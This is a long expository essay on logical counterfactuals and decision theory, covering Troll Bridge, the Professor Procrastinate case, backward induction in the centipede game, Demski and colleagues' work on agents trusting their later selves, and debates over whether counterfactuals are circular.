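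*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the problem to the step from "the agent takes the first act" to "its search succeeded". Because the search causes the act, this step reasons from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took the first act. Pearl's method avoids such steps by cutting the links into a node, but logic has no good equivalent yet. Line 3 of the troll proof is the same step, which suggests that the agent's mistake there is more general than a failure of self-confidence.

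*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding the premise that Peano arithmetic is consistent to the supposition that the agent takes the first act. These premises contradict each other, so every statement follows from them, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. A short proof shows that the payoff is 10, because one can read this off the universe's program. Proving that the payoff is 0 takes longer, because it requires proving Gödel's second theorem. Ranking answers by the length of their proofs now favours 10.

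This is close to the assumption of correct reasoning, since it holds the consistency of the logic fixed while the agent imagines acting. Unlike that assumption, it also provides a way to decide which consequences of a contradictory supposition to take seriously. The method gives more definite answers about some impossibilities than others. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long, but very little about what would follow if an easily refuted claim were true. However, according to a note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which required generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

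### Crossing by disbelieving the proof

*Passing Troll Bridge* instead designs an agent that wouldn't believe the proof of disaster. The agent uses logical induction, which treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Simulated traders buy and sell these shares. In this version of the problem, a successful crossing is worth 1, an explosion is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.5. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as a random experiment.

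In the usual design, the market limits traders' bets according to how much they could lose. Once somebody proves that crossing fails, betting on failure carries no risk, so one small trader can bet an enormous sum and outweigh everyone who disagrees. The agent then believes the proof and crosses only as an experiment. The troll punishes those crossings, so the proof's conclusion comes true. Löb's theorem needs this step from a proof of failure to actual failure, and the post finds that ordinary logical inductors appear able to fail at the bridge as a result. The same loophole may also allow spurious counterfactuals to return in the five-and-ten problem.

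The modified design also limits the number of shares that anyone can trade at once, even on a safe bet. It gives a large starting budget to a trader called the enforcer, which bets that crossing succeeds. The enforcer starts buying whenever the price falls below 51 cents and commits its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. The agent assigns staying a value very close to 0.5, so crossing looks slightly better while the enforcer has money.

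The enforcer should stay rich. Each time the agent crosses on purpose, the enforcer collects a dollar on shares that cost it about 51 cents, and the traders on the other side lose about 49 cents a share. If a proof of disaster appeared, those traders would have too little money left to move the price, so the agent would disbelieve the proof and cross safely. A proof of disaster therefore no longer causes disaster, and by the same reasoning as before, no such proof appears.

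*Passing Troll Bridge* calls its solution "horribly hacky" and says that the true one probably won't need random experiments. Because prices now respond to proofs too slowly, some traders can exploit the delay with rapidly growing bets. The market therefore no longer qualifies as a logical inductor, though the post claims that it keeps all the good properties that the original paper proved. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that a player who keeps making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up.

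The enforcer is also there because a designer wanted the agent to cross. A designer could just as easily create a trader that bets on wolves mauling the agent if it takes the 10 in five-and-ten. In the usual market, a proof that the 10 is safe would let other traders overwhelm this one immediately. With the limit on trades, it would presumably lose its influence only gradually, through the rare experiments in which the agent takes the 10 and meets no wolves.

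In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that weakening an agent's trust in logic in this way is unprincipled. Every epistemic reason favours restoring that trust, since a trader can make a risk-free profit by betting on a proved statement at less than full price. But an agent with its trust restored would stop crossing the bridge. Demski wants an agent that raises a statement's probability to 1 as soon as it has a proof, and still crosses.

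## Whether later choices should be assumed correct

In chess, a queen sacrifice may be worth making only if White goes on to find the right knight move. The value of many other options also depends on what the agent or someone else does next. An agent comparing such options can assume that everyone will choose correctly from then on, or try to predict what they will actually do. Moral philosophers have debated which approach is right using cases of weak-willed people, and game theorists have debated it using games in which two players take turns.

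### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter made it famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, he could write the review, but he would keep putting it off and never write it. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5 (the editor finds a less suitable reviewer), and accepting without writing is worth 0.

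Possibilists think he should accept. They hold that an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), and the best series here is to accept and then write. Actualists think he should decline, because they compare what would in fact happen, and accepting would bring 0. The two sides can agree about everything the professor is able to do and still disagree about whether his ability to write the review matters when he isn't going to use it.

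Philosophers in this debate usually write as though there is a definite fact about what he would do. If there is only a probability p that he would write the review, accepting is worth

10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

and an actualist will tell him to accept only if p is more than 0.5. A possibilist tells him to accept whatever p is, as if it were 1.

The possibilist's assumption that later choices will be correct isn't circular. We can see that a professor who has accepted does better to write the review than not to, without deciding whether he should have accepted. But the assumption is false of this professor, and acting on it could be disastrous. Suppose that a missing review would do 1,000 units of harm. According to possibilism, he should still accept, but if he does, he won't write the review, which is the worst outcome available.

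A friend who knew the professor's habits would tell him to decline. Possibilists can agree that she should say this and still think that what she says is false. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists also distinguish the professor's obligation to accept from his conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review. This concedes a good deal, because a professor who knows his own habits has to give the editor an answer today, and only the conditional obligation takes those habits into account.

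Actualism has an ugly consequence of its own. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. He is able to kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill someone today. More generally, it lets people escape obligations by being disposed to behave badly, even when they have that disposition only because they intend to behave badly.

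Jackson and Pargetter defend a version of actualism on which the professor ought to decline, and also ought to accept and write the review, since that is his best complete plan. He can't do both, and they agree that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything he ought. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they answer that the professor can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he wouldn't write it after accepting, so he would have had no obligation to decline. The drawback is that, on this view, the professor ought to accept and write the review, but ought not to accept.

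Goldman came to think that a later act is a relevant option only if the agent would perform it if he now wanted to. Philosophers call such views securitist. If a firm resolution this morning would get the review written, the professor should make the resolution and accept. If he would put off the review whatever he resolved, he has to treat his later conduct as something he can't now control.

Control matters even more when the acts happen at the same time. In another of Goldman's cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes, which is illegal. She controls the steering wheel as well as the accelerator, so she can decide not to change lanes and has no need to predict whether she will. This weakens the apparent case for telling her to accelerate, which is that she would disrupt traffic less if she accelerated while changing lanes. An agent can treat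 getting its present choice right as up to it, but it can count on a later choice only to the extent that it can secure that choice now.

When the professor can't guarantee that he'll write the review, predicting that he won't may help to make the prediction true. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who sees willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. Someone who has often resisted temptation can predict that she will resist again, which gives her a reason to keep the bargain, while someone who has often given in expects to give in again and stops making commitments. If the professor puts p at 0.4, accepting seems to be worth 4, so he declines. He would also decline later invitations, so even if he has since become more reliable, he never writes a review that would show it.

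### Solving a game from the end

Nobody can guarantee another person's later choice by making a resolution. Game theorists usually predict such choices by assuming that the other players will choose correctly. In games where the players move in turn and see every earlier move, this assumption leads to backward induction, which solves the game by working back from the last choice to the first.

A standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal published in 1981. Two players take turns, and at each turn, or "node", the player can stop the game or go on.

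| Where play ends | Who stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Node 2 | Player 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Node 3 | Player 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Node 4 | Player 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After node 4 | Nobody | 5 | 3 |

At node 4, player 2 gets 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so she stops. At node 3, player 1 foresees this, so he expects 2 from going on and takes 3 by stopping. At node 2, player 2 foresees that he will stop and leave her with 1, so she stops and takes 2. At node 1, player 1 foresees that he would get 0 by going on, so he stops and takes 1. Both players would have done better if neither had stopped.

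Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players reach the backward induction outcome if they have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that they are all rational, all know that they are, all know that they all know it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out his model of knowledge. The model has a set of possible states, each of which specifies what every player would do at every node. A player knows whatever is true in all the states that she can't distinguish from the actual one.

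In the theorem, players are rational only if they choose rationally at each of their nodes, including nodes that they know nobody will reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality. In the centipede game, player 1 stops at node 1 because of what player 2 would do at node 2. But if player 2 reached node 2, player 1 would already have made a move that correct reasoning was supposed to rule out. The argument for stopping seems to depend on player 2 still believing that player 1 is rational after he has given her a reason not to.

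Aumann thinks this objection is unsound, and in *On the Centipede Game* (1998) he shows how to avoid the issue in this game. The new proof requires the players to be rational only at nodes they reach. Player 2 would never go on at node 4, so play must stop somewhere. Suppose that, with common knowledge of rationality, play could get as far as node 3 but no further. Player 2 would then know at node 2 that going on brings her 1, while stopping brings her 2. A rational player would stop, so play couldn't reach node 3. The same reasoning shows that play can't end at node 4 or node 2, so it must end at node 1.

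This proof doesn't address how a rational player would respond to an irrational move. It shows that player 2 won't reach node 2, but not what she should do there. Aumann notes that in other games, common knowledge that the players are rational at the nodes they reach doesn't generally lead to the backward induction outcome.

Even in the centipede game, the result depends on when we judge a choice. Aumann describes a three-node version in which Ann moves first and third and Bob moves second. Ann will go on at node 1 and stop at node 3. As far as Bob knows at the start, though, she might stop at node 1 but be someone who would have gone on at node 3 if she had reached it. In that case, Bob would have done better to go on at node 2. So if we judge Bob by what he knows at the start, he counts as rational when he goes on, because he can't be sure that it is a mistake. Once Ann has gone on at node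 1, he knows that she will stop at node 3 and that he should stop first. Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it.

### Explaining a surprising move

Suppose, then, that player 1 goes on at node 1. Let q be the probability that he will also go on at node 3. Player 2 can get 2 by stopping now. If she goes on, she gets 1 if he stops at node 3, and 4 if he doesn't, because she can then stop at node 4. Going on is worth

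1 × (1 − q) + 4 × q = 1 + 3q

which is more than 2 if q is more than 1/3. Whether she should go on depends on why she thinks player 1 did.

| Why player 1 went on at node 1 | What he will do at node 3 | Better choice for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He slipped | Stop, unless he slips again | Stop |
| He hoped that player 2 would go on, so that he could take 3 | Stop | Stop |
| He always goes on | Go on | Go on |

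Player 1 can have the hope in the middle row without being irrational. If player 2 goes on with probability r, player 1's expected payoff from going on and then stopping at node 3 is 3r. This is more than the 1 he gets by stopping immediately if r is more than 1/3.

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore claims that rational players wouldn't necessarily follow their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from them. He had questioned the principle in 1987 and believed this claim had since become generally accepted, but he still had to contend with Aumann's theorem. In *The Backward Induction Paradox*, Pettit and Sugden (1989) raise a related objection about a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Backward induction implies that both players defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument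 relies on the players believing that they will be rational in later rounds, a belief that Pettit and Sugden argue is unjustified.

*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies that the players need only lack the belief that they will be irrational later. On this view, someone who makes a decision may presume that she will carry it out until she has a reason to withdraw the presumption. The traditional argument concludes that two initially rational players would always defect, whereas the new one concludes, more modestly, that they would *decide* always to defect. This seems a fair description of what a player can work out in advance, but it leaves open what she should do if the other player cooperates in the first round.

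Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the players' initial beliefs and their policies for revising them after a surprise. He proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality doesn't imply backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, uses a single formal model to show that both results are correct under their own assumptions. Both concern players who would be rational at a node if they reached it, but Aumann and Stalnaker interpret that "if" differently.

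Asheim (1999) compares Aumann's theorem with a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath that also seems to conflict with it. Ben-Porath's players are certain of one another's rationality at the beginning of the game, which isn't enough for backward induction. Asheim connects backward induction with a stronger condition, that in every subgame (the part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves) players believe their opponents will choose rationally. Player 2 must therefore expect player 1 to choose rationally at node 3 even though player 1 has just chosen irrationally. This is a further assumption about player 1, though a consistent one, since people who make one mistake don't always make another.

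*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) makes a similar assumption for games in which players may learn of one another's changes of strategy. Each player believes that even if she switched to a different strategy, the others would still be rational and would still believe that she is rational. The definition doesn't require her to believe that she herself would still be rational, because she may be imagining a switch to a worse strategy.

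Reinhard Selten's 1975 idea of a "trembling hand" gives a reason to keep believing this. Suppose players always intend to make the best choice, but at each node they have a small, independent chance of doing something else by accident. Player 2 can then explain the first move as a slip. If slips happen one time in 100, q is 0.01, going on is worth 1.03, and she should stop.

But slips are only one explanation, and player 2 needn't have thought the alternatives likely beforehand. Say that she gave a probability of 0.05 to player 1 being someone who always goes on, and 0.95 to him being a backward inducer who slips one time in 100. After he goes on, the probability that he always does so is

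0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

Going on is now worth about 3.5 to her. An initial probability of 1 in 200 would have been enough to make going on better than stopping. In a longer game, the slips become even harder to believe. If someone initially gave the same explanation a probability of one in a million, they should consider it about as likely as three slips after player 1 has gone on three times.

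These figures assume that a backward inducer goes on only by accident. But if he expects player 2 to reason this way, he has a motive to go on deliberately and then stop at node 3, where he gets 3. Once player 2 expects that, player 1's first move is weaker evidence that he always goes on. Aumann himself pointed out in 1992 that a small departure from common knowledge of rationality can lead to outcomes very different from the backward-induction outcome.

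Another way to save backward induction is to let player 2 change her mind about what player 1 wants. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (2004), Perea requires players to believe at every point that their opponents are following an optimal strategy. After a surprising move, players instead revise their beliefs about their opponents' preferences, as little as possible. At node 2, player 2 might conclude that player 1 prefers ending the game at node 2 to ending it at node 1, perhaps because he wanted her to have the 2. That would explain his move without giving him any reason to go on at node 3, so she should stop.

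Perea's players thus keep the assumption of correct reasoning and revise some other assumption, as an agent does when it supposes that it reasoned correctly to an option it will reject. The argument then depends mostly on the requirement of minimal change. If player 1 was generous at node 1, it seems at least as natural to expect generosity at node 3, and then player 2 should go on.

Some theories don't assume common knowledge of rationality. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) builds on Sergei Artemov's proposal that players choose the action with the highest payoff they know they will get. If this means the highest guaranteed payoff, players who know nothing about each other will still stop at every node of the short centipede game. For instance, player 2 is sure of 2 if she stops at node 2, but only of 1 if she goes on. Caution alone therefore produces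 the backward induction outcome here, and player 1's first move doesn't affect player 2's choice. But under this rule she would also stop if she were 99 per cent confident that player 1 would go on.

### When an agent can trust its later self

Professor Procrastinate might do well to pay the editor a deposit that he loses if the review never arrives. If he wants to bind his later self like this, he doesn't trust it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in a similar way, so that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The paper asks when an agent will trust its own later decisions, mainly out of concern about whether an AI system that can modify itself will keep its safeguards. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that self-trust is the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. The theorems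 in *Understanding Trust* are about abstract agents that maximise expected utility. Earlier research dealt with agents that must prove their actions are good, and Löb's theorem made it hard for such agents to trust successors.

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates acts using the agent's original probabilities. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

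They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance leaves its later self nothing to decide. Trust is more interesting when the agent can't predict what its later self will do, so they turn to an older version, UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time in response to what the agent observes.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets what it pressed, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other turn with probability x, green is worth 10(1 − x) and red is worth 5x. Red looks better when x is more than 2/3, so an agent that is confident enough that it presses red on the other turn will press red both times and get 5 dollars instead of 10.

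Such an agent would like to modify itself, so the theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude problems like this. Demski and colleagues first assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each act in it also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they criticise their own proof because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The proof therefore assumes most of the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain.

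In the main theorem, the agent reasons about how it decides. The theorem allows only modifications that force a single later act and can't trigger further modifications. The agent compares such a modification with leaving its later self free.

1. Modifying itself is worth as much as making the same outward move now and later taking the forced act anyway. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
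2. That can't be worth more than the best possible pair of a present act and a later act.
3. If the agent makes its best present move, and knows only that its later act will be the one from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair.
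5. The agent is certain that its later self will take whichever act looks best.
6. So leaving its later self free is at least as good as modifying it.

Line 5 comes close to assuming that the later self reasons correctly. The agent needs to know that it will follow the rule, which somebody could check by reading its code, but it doesn't need to know which act it will choose. The professor doesn't meet this requirement. He is sure that writing the review will be the better choice, but he isn't certain that he will do what looks best, and the theorem gives him no reason to become certain.

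Demski and colleagues are more worried about line 3. To satisfy it, an agent must already know the value of its later choice or overestimate that value. They compare knowing the value in advance to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

To see what the assumption excludes, leave the present act aside and suppose that an agent will later choose between two boxes. It expects 10 from the left box and 5 from the right. But it hasn't carried out the full comparison, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this will favour the right box. If it regards that result as a mere error, leaving the choice open is worth

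0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

and the agent would pay up to 2 to commit itself to the left box now. If it thinks instead that the comparison will favour the right box only when that box is really worth more, say 12, leaving the choice open is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8

and it should keep its options open. The agent's uncertainty about what it will choose is the same in both cases. What differs is whether it expects its later reasoning to be right when it disagrees with what the agent thinks now.

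Demski and colleagues hope to replace line 3 with a realistic account of agents that are unsure of the results of their own calculations. They would start from logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so they are a poor standard for judging later choices. The theorems also don't cover agents that simply act on their latest beliefs. According to *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski's current project is to find out when one logical inductor that updates its beliefs should trust another.

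## Whether every account of counterfactuals is circular

Every view discussed so far needs a method for working out what would happen if an agent took an option it won't take. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong claims that nobody can explain or justify such a method without already using counterfactuals. If he is right, nobody who compares options can avoid this circularity. The circularity that comes from assuming an agent reasons correctly is narrower, and the agent can avoid it by dropping that assumption.

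### From crazy counterfactuals back to the start

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong starts by rejecting David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If they aren't, Leong reasons, people must construct counterfactuals, and must do so for some purpose. To find that purpose, he asks why nobody constructs crazy ones, such as one where the world explodes if a person publishes a blog post, or one where the future is filled in with random events. His answer has several steps.

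1. We avoid crazy counterfactuals because agents who used them would get worse results.
2. To judge this, we compare how different agents would do across a range of possible worlds, by their average payoff or some other measure.
3. So we need to decide which worlds are possible. Someone could count only two, our own and one with unicorns and fountains of gold.
4. We reject that choice because an agent who planned for only those two worlds would get worse results.
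5. But "worse results" again means worse across the worlds we consider possible, which takes us back to line 2.

An agent that starts with a particular set of worlds will therefore conclude that agents who use the same set choose best. Leong accepts this. He thinks the alternative is to reach a point where we can give no justification at all, which he finds no better. He compares his view to Kant's claim that people impose certain basic concepts on experience, but he wants evidence to be able to change the concepts, as relativity changed ideas about space and time that Kant had considered fixed. He also admits that he struggled to see how to turn this insight into a concrete theory of counterfactuals.

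The first step is too quick because, as one commenter pointed out under a later post, a person can reject Lewis's view and still be a moderate realist about possibilities. A moderate realist could say that crazy counterfactuals are false without showing that they are useless. She would still need to explain how she knows they are false, so the argument might be restated as one about knowledge.

On 1 January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post about the idea. The announcement, *$1000 USD prize*, claims that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective. This claim goes beyond the steps above, which concern justification. A person might need counterfactuals to justify using them, yet be able to explain what counterfactuals are in other terms.

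In a footnote, Leong replies that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but wouldn't understand what they were doing. He adds that we couldn't even describe the manipulation without saying things like "if given string of symbols s, do y". This second point seems weak, because one can write such a rule as a table that pairs each string with a response and doesn't mention what would have happened. Leong could borrow Demski's objection to Taylor and answer that the table includes responses to strings nobody ever enters. Taylor regards those responses as logical facts. If she is right, the claim about meaning fails, although the circle of justification remains.

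### Circles with an outside check

Some circular explanations are harmless. A physics teacher may explain force as what accelerates a mass, and mass as what resists a force. Students can still learn both concepts together by pulling trolleys with a spring and checking whether the concepts predict how the trolleys move. The argument that Harris is honest because he says so cannot be tested this way.

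Leong's circle is usually harmless. A person who expects the world to explode when he publishes a post can publish it and find out that he was wrong. But if the expectation stops him from publishing, he never finds out, like the agent in five-and-ten that never takes the 10 because it believes that doing so would get it nothing.

The blogger can still look at what happened when other people published posts. A commenter on the prize proposed something similar, an account of counterfactuals that starts from assumptions of symmetry and needs no counterfactual assumptions. The commenter conceded that on this account counterfactuals exist much more rarely than we want them to. Taylor argued in the same discussion that two theories can't disagree about a single situation unless they differ in some possible case, so experimenters create several situations and assume that they are alike. The blogger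 would similarly have to assume that his post resembles the others in every way that matters, and it is hard to say what "matters" means without asking what would make a difference to the outcome.

The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that counterfactuals and value are defined in a tight circle, and that the circle helps to identify which conditional is suited to deliberation. The two closed boxes illustrate how this might work. Suppose the 10 dollars are in the right-hand box. On one reading of "if", an agent that is sure it chooses well accepts "If I take the left box, I get 10". On another reading, the agent would get 5. If the value of an act is the value of what would happen if the agent did it, taking the left box is worth 10 dollars on the first reading and 5 on the second. We can already tell that taking the left box would be a 5 dollar mistake, so deliberation needs the second reading.

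This circle is harmless because we can judge the value of taking the left box without first settling what "if" means. In Newcomb's problem we can't, because people dispute the value of taking both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers can each complete the circle with a different conditional, and neither conditional gives the other side a reason to change its mind.

### Can causation come first?

Several people replied to Leong that Pearl's work had already solved the problem. For example, someone sees that a sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, and wonders whether the pavement would have been dry with the sprinkler off. Under Pearl's method, she first uses what she has seen to estimate whether it is also raining. She then sets the sprinkler to "off" in her causal network and predicts the state of the pavement. One entrant argued that counterfactuals are plainly not circular once we explain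 them this way, as a combination of prediction and intervention.

The calculation itself isn't circular, but it needs a causal network. One of Pearl's defenders acknowledged that causal concepts require stronger assumptions than statistical ones, so observations of sprinklers and pavements don't determine the network by themselves. Leong objected that Pearl's approach belongs to causal decision theory, which he said most people on the forum had rejected because of Newcomb's problem. Another commenter disputed this, saying that most had instead rejected Newcomb's problem as a test.

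Taylor raised a different difficulty. Suppose a demon watches for violations of the laws of physics and will destroy the universe if it finds one. It will never find one, so it shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But in a deterministic world, a causal theorist who imagines taking an option she won't take may be imagining a physically impossible event. If so, she should expect the demon to destroy the universe if she takes any option other than her actual one. To avoid this conclusion, she has to imagine that the demon doesn't notice the change, and nothing she has observed gives her a reason to imagine that.

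The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* by tailcalled, also starts from causation. In it, tailcalled holds that causation is real and that counterfactuals are useful inventions, which we make by imagining changes to a causal system. For example, "poisonous" is hard to define by chemical structure but much easier to define by what would happen to someone who ate the substance.

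One difficulty for the argument that causation is real is that the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in reverse, so they don't show whether earlier states produce later ones or later states produce earlier ones. But the universe began in a state of low entropy, roughly meaning a highly ordered one, and has become less ordered since. If it had started from its final state and run backwards, that state would have had to be one of the very rare disordered states that lead back to an ordered one. According to tailcalled, it is hard to see how anything could have selected such a state except by starting from the ordered one.

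A commenter replied that the ordered beginning needs explaining too. It is also unclear whether the argument proves that causes exist or only that the past differs from the future. Some philosophers would deny that causation is more basic than counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement about laws of nature, which Marc Lange analyses in terms of counterfactuals, while Tim Maudlin analyses counterfactuals in terms of laws. Someone who defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened will think that tailcalled's argument still relies on counterfactuals. But the argument doesn't beg the question against Leong, because someone can find the evidence from entropy persuasive without having a view about counterfactuals.

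### What evolution could have selected

Next, tailcalled considers a designer choosing the code for an AI system before switching it on. Two candidate programs give the same outputs, except that one follows causal decision theory in some cases where the other doesn't. In those cases, causal decision theory selects the output with the highest expected utility, so the designer should expect the program that follows it to do at least as well as the other.

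This proof sketch makes three assumptions: the code affects the world only through its outputs, the program has unlimited computing power, and the designer cares only about consequences. As tailcalled says, none of these is realistic. For instance, if the code is in a public repository, others can read it and predict what the program will do. The program may then face problems like Newcomb's, in which causal decision theory fails.

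The designer already has to reason about what would happen if they chose different code, so the sketch only extends causal reasoning from one choice to many. Evolution can replace the designer. It produces organisms with slightly different DNA, and some reproduce more than others, so nobody has to imagine how each variant would have done. This lets tailcalled report that agents who reason causally left more descendants and became the most common kind, rather than claim that they *would* do better.

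This is the best reply to Leong because it replaces an imagined comparison with a real one. But reporting that causal reasoners left more descendants leaves open whether they did so *because* they reasoned causally. tailcalled finds the causal description more enlightening but concedes that it may bring back some of Leong's circularity.

Selection could also have favoured only habits that made a difference in situations our ancestors faced. They dropped stones and ate berries, but seldom if ever met anyone who could predict their choices by reading their source code. Holding the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem would therefore have served them as well as letting it vary. Evolution may explain why people find counterfactuals natural, and may even give them some reason to trust the ordinary ones, but it does not settle which kind to use in the disputed cases.

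Another commenter thought that the puzzle might come from self-reference. If people take a counterfactual about their own behaviour as the central example, they may blame counterfactuals for a paradox that arises from reasoning about oneself. This explanation fits Taylor's robot, which runs into difficulty only because it has read its own code. But it doesn't answer Leong's argument, which never requires the agents to reason about themselves and also applies to the claim that a lamp would have worked if somebody had charged its battery.

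### Why results can't choose between decision theories

Comparing how much each decision theory earns may not settle the dispute. Leong links to an article by Caspar Oesterheld suggesting there may be no performance measure for comparing decision theories, because any such measure might already depend on one of them. A commenter made the same objection to tailcalled's proof sketch.

Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose two evaluators compare a program that takes one box with a program that takes both. One evaluator lets the prediction change with the program and ranks the one-boxing program higher, while the other keeps the prediction fixed and ranks the two-boxing program higher.

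Simulating a thousand rounds wouldn't help, because the one-boxing programs would end up richer, but the evaluator who keeps the prediction fixed would answer that they had been offered fuller boxes. If "one-boxers do better" means that this agent would do better by taking one box, it therefore begs the question, since only someone who already lets the prediction vary will accept it.

A starting point doesn't always confirm itself, although Leong's first post suggested it would. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* discusses Stephen Casper's argument, in which an agent outside the universe uses causal decision theory to choose the source code of an agent inside it. Casper argues that the agent inside should use functional decision theory. In tailcalled's sketch, a designer who also reasons causally picks a causal program instead. The two results are compatible because tailcalled assumes that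 nobody can read the program's code. If the designer chooses the code before any prediction, both sides can agree on what that choice will cause, so the comparison isn't circular. It becomes circular when the prediction has already been made and the evaluators disagree about whether to hold it fixed.

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that the difficulty is more general. They consider four possible meanings of "performing well" and find that none offers much guidance by itself.

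Performing well could mean avoiding choices that are certain to leave the agent worse off than some alternative. Dutch book arguments, like Demski's against causal decision theory, rely on this standard. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that many ways of deciding meet it. An agent whose probabilities are ranges, such as "between 20 and 60 per cent", can also avoid sure losses if it chooses among its plans by a suitable rule. The standard also doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should start with.

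A method might instead count as performing well if its results approach the best possible ones after enough trial and error. This standard requires the agent to observe the results it cares about and to have unlimited chances to try again. Neither condition holds for the irreversible catastrophes that some people worry about.

Relying on past success seems more practical, but an agent needs a reason to expect it to continue. Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest that gut feelings may be good for judging people and bad for predicting the stock market, and that we can say roughly why. That explanation relies on beliefs about what made the method succeed. If we justify those beliefs by their past success, we need another reason to expect that success to continue. They think the regress must end in principles we accept for reasons other than their results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler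 hypotheses. They cite Yudkowsky's observation that the razor's record can't support it. The hypothesis that the razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops fits all the evidence up to that date, and we reject it only because it is more complicated.

That defence of Occam's razor is harmfully circular, since it gives someone who doubts the razor no reason to accept it. Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume any view about which decision theory is right. It also leaves a role for experiments. *The Learning Trap* compares simulated agents, including one with precise probabilities and two that treat some options as incomparable. It finds that, in environments with feedback, incomparability itself barely worsens performance. Both sides can learn from this, but they still have to decide whether the situation they care about provides such feedback.

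### Letting cases decide

In the fourth sense, a theory performs well if it recommends what already seems right. Many people are sure that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, and they treat causal decision theory's recommendation to defect as evidence against it. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that someone who judges acts by their consequences can't also use a particular act to test whether a theory is rational.

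DiGiovanni has since developed this objection. He imagines a friend who plays a dice game too complicated for him to work out the odds. Playing seems right to the friend, so he assigns high probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins, then cites the expected value as his reason to play. According to DiGiovanni, people make the same mistake when they adopt a decision theory because it gives the verdict they wanted. The verdict that one should cooperate is only a claim that there are decisive reasons to cooperate, so it can't be one of those reasons.

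DiGiovanni still thinks such verdicts help people find reasons. In the case of the copy, the reason might be that cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates. Or it might be that a person *is* her decision algorithm, so she also determines what the copy does. He wants us to assess each reason by itself and check whether it fits with others we find compelling. A strong intuition could also be evidence of a reason nobody has stated yet, but he has seen no track record showing that intuitions about such cases are reliable.

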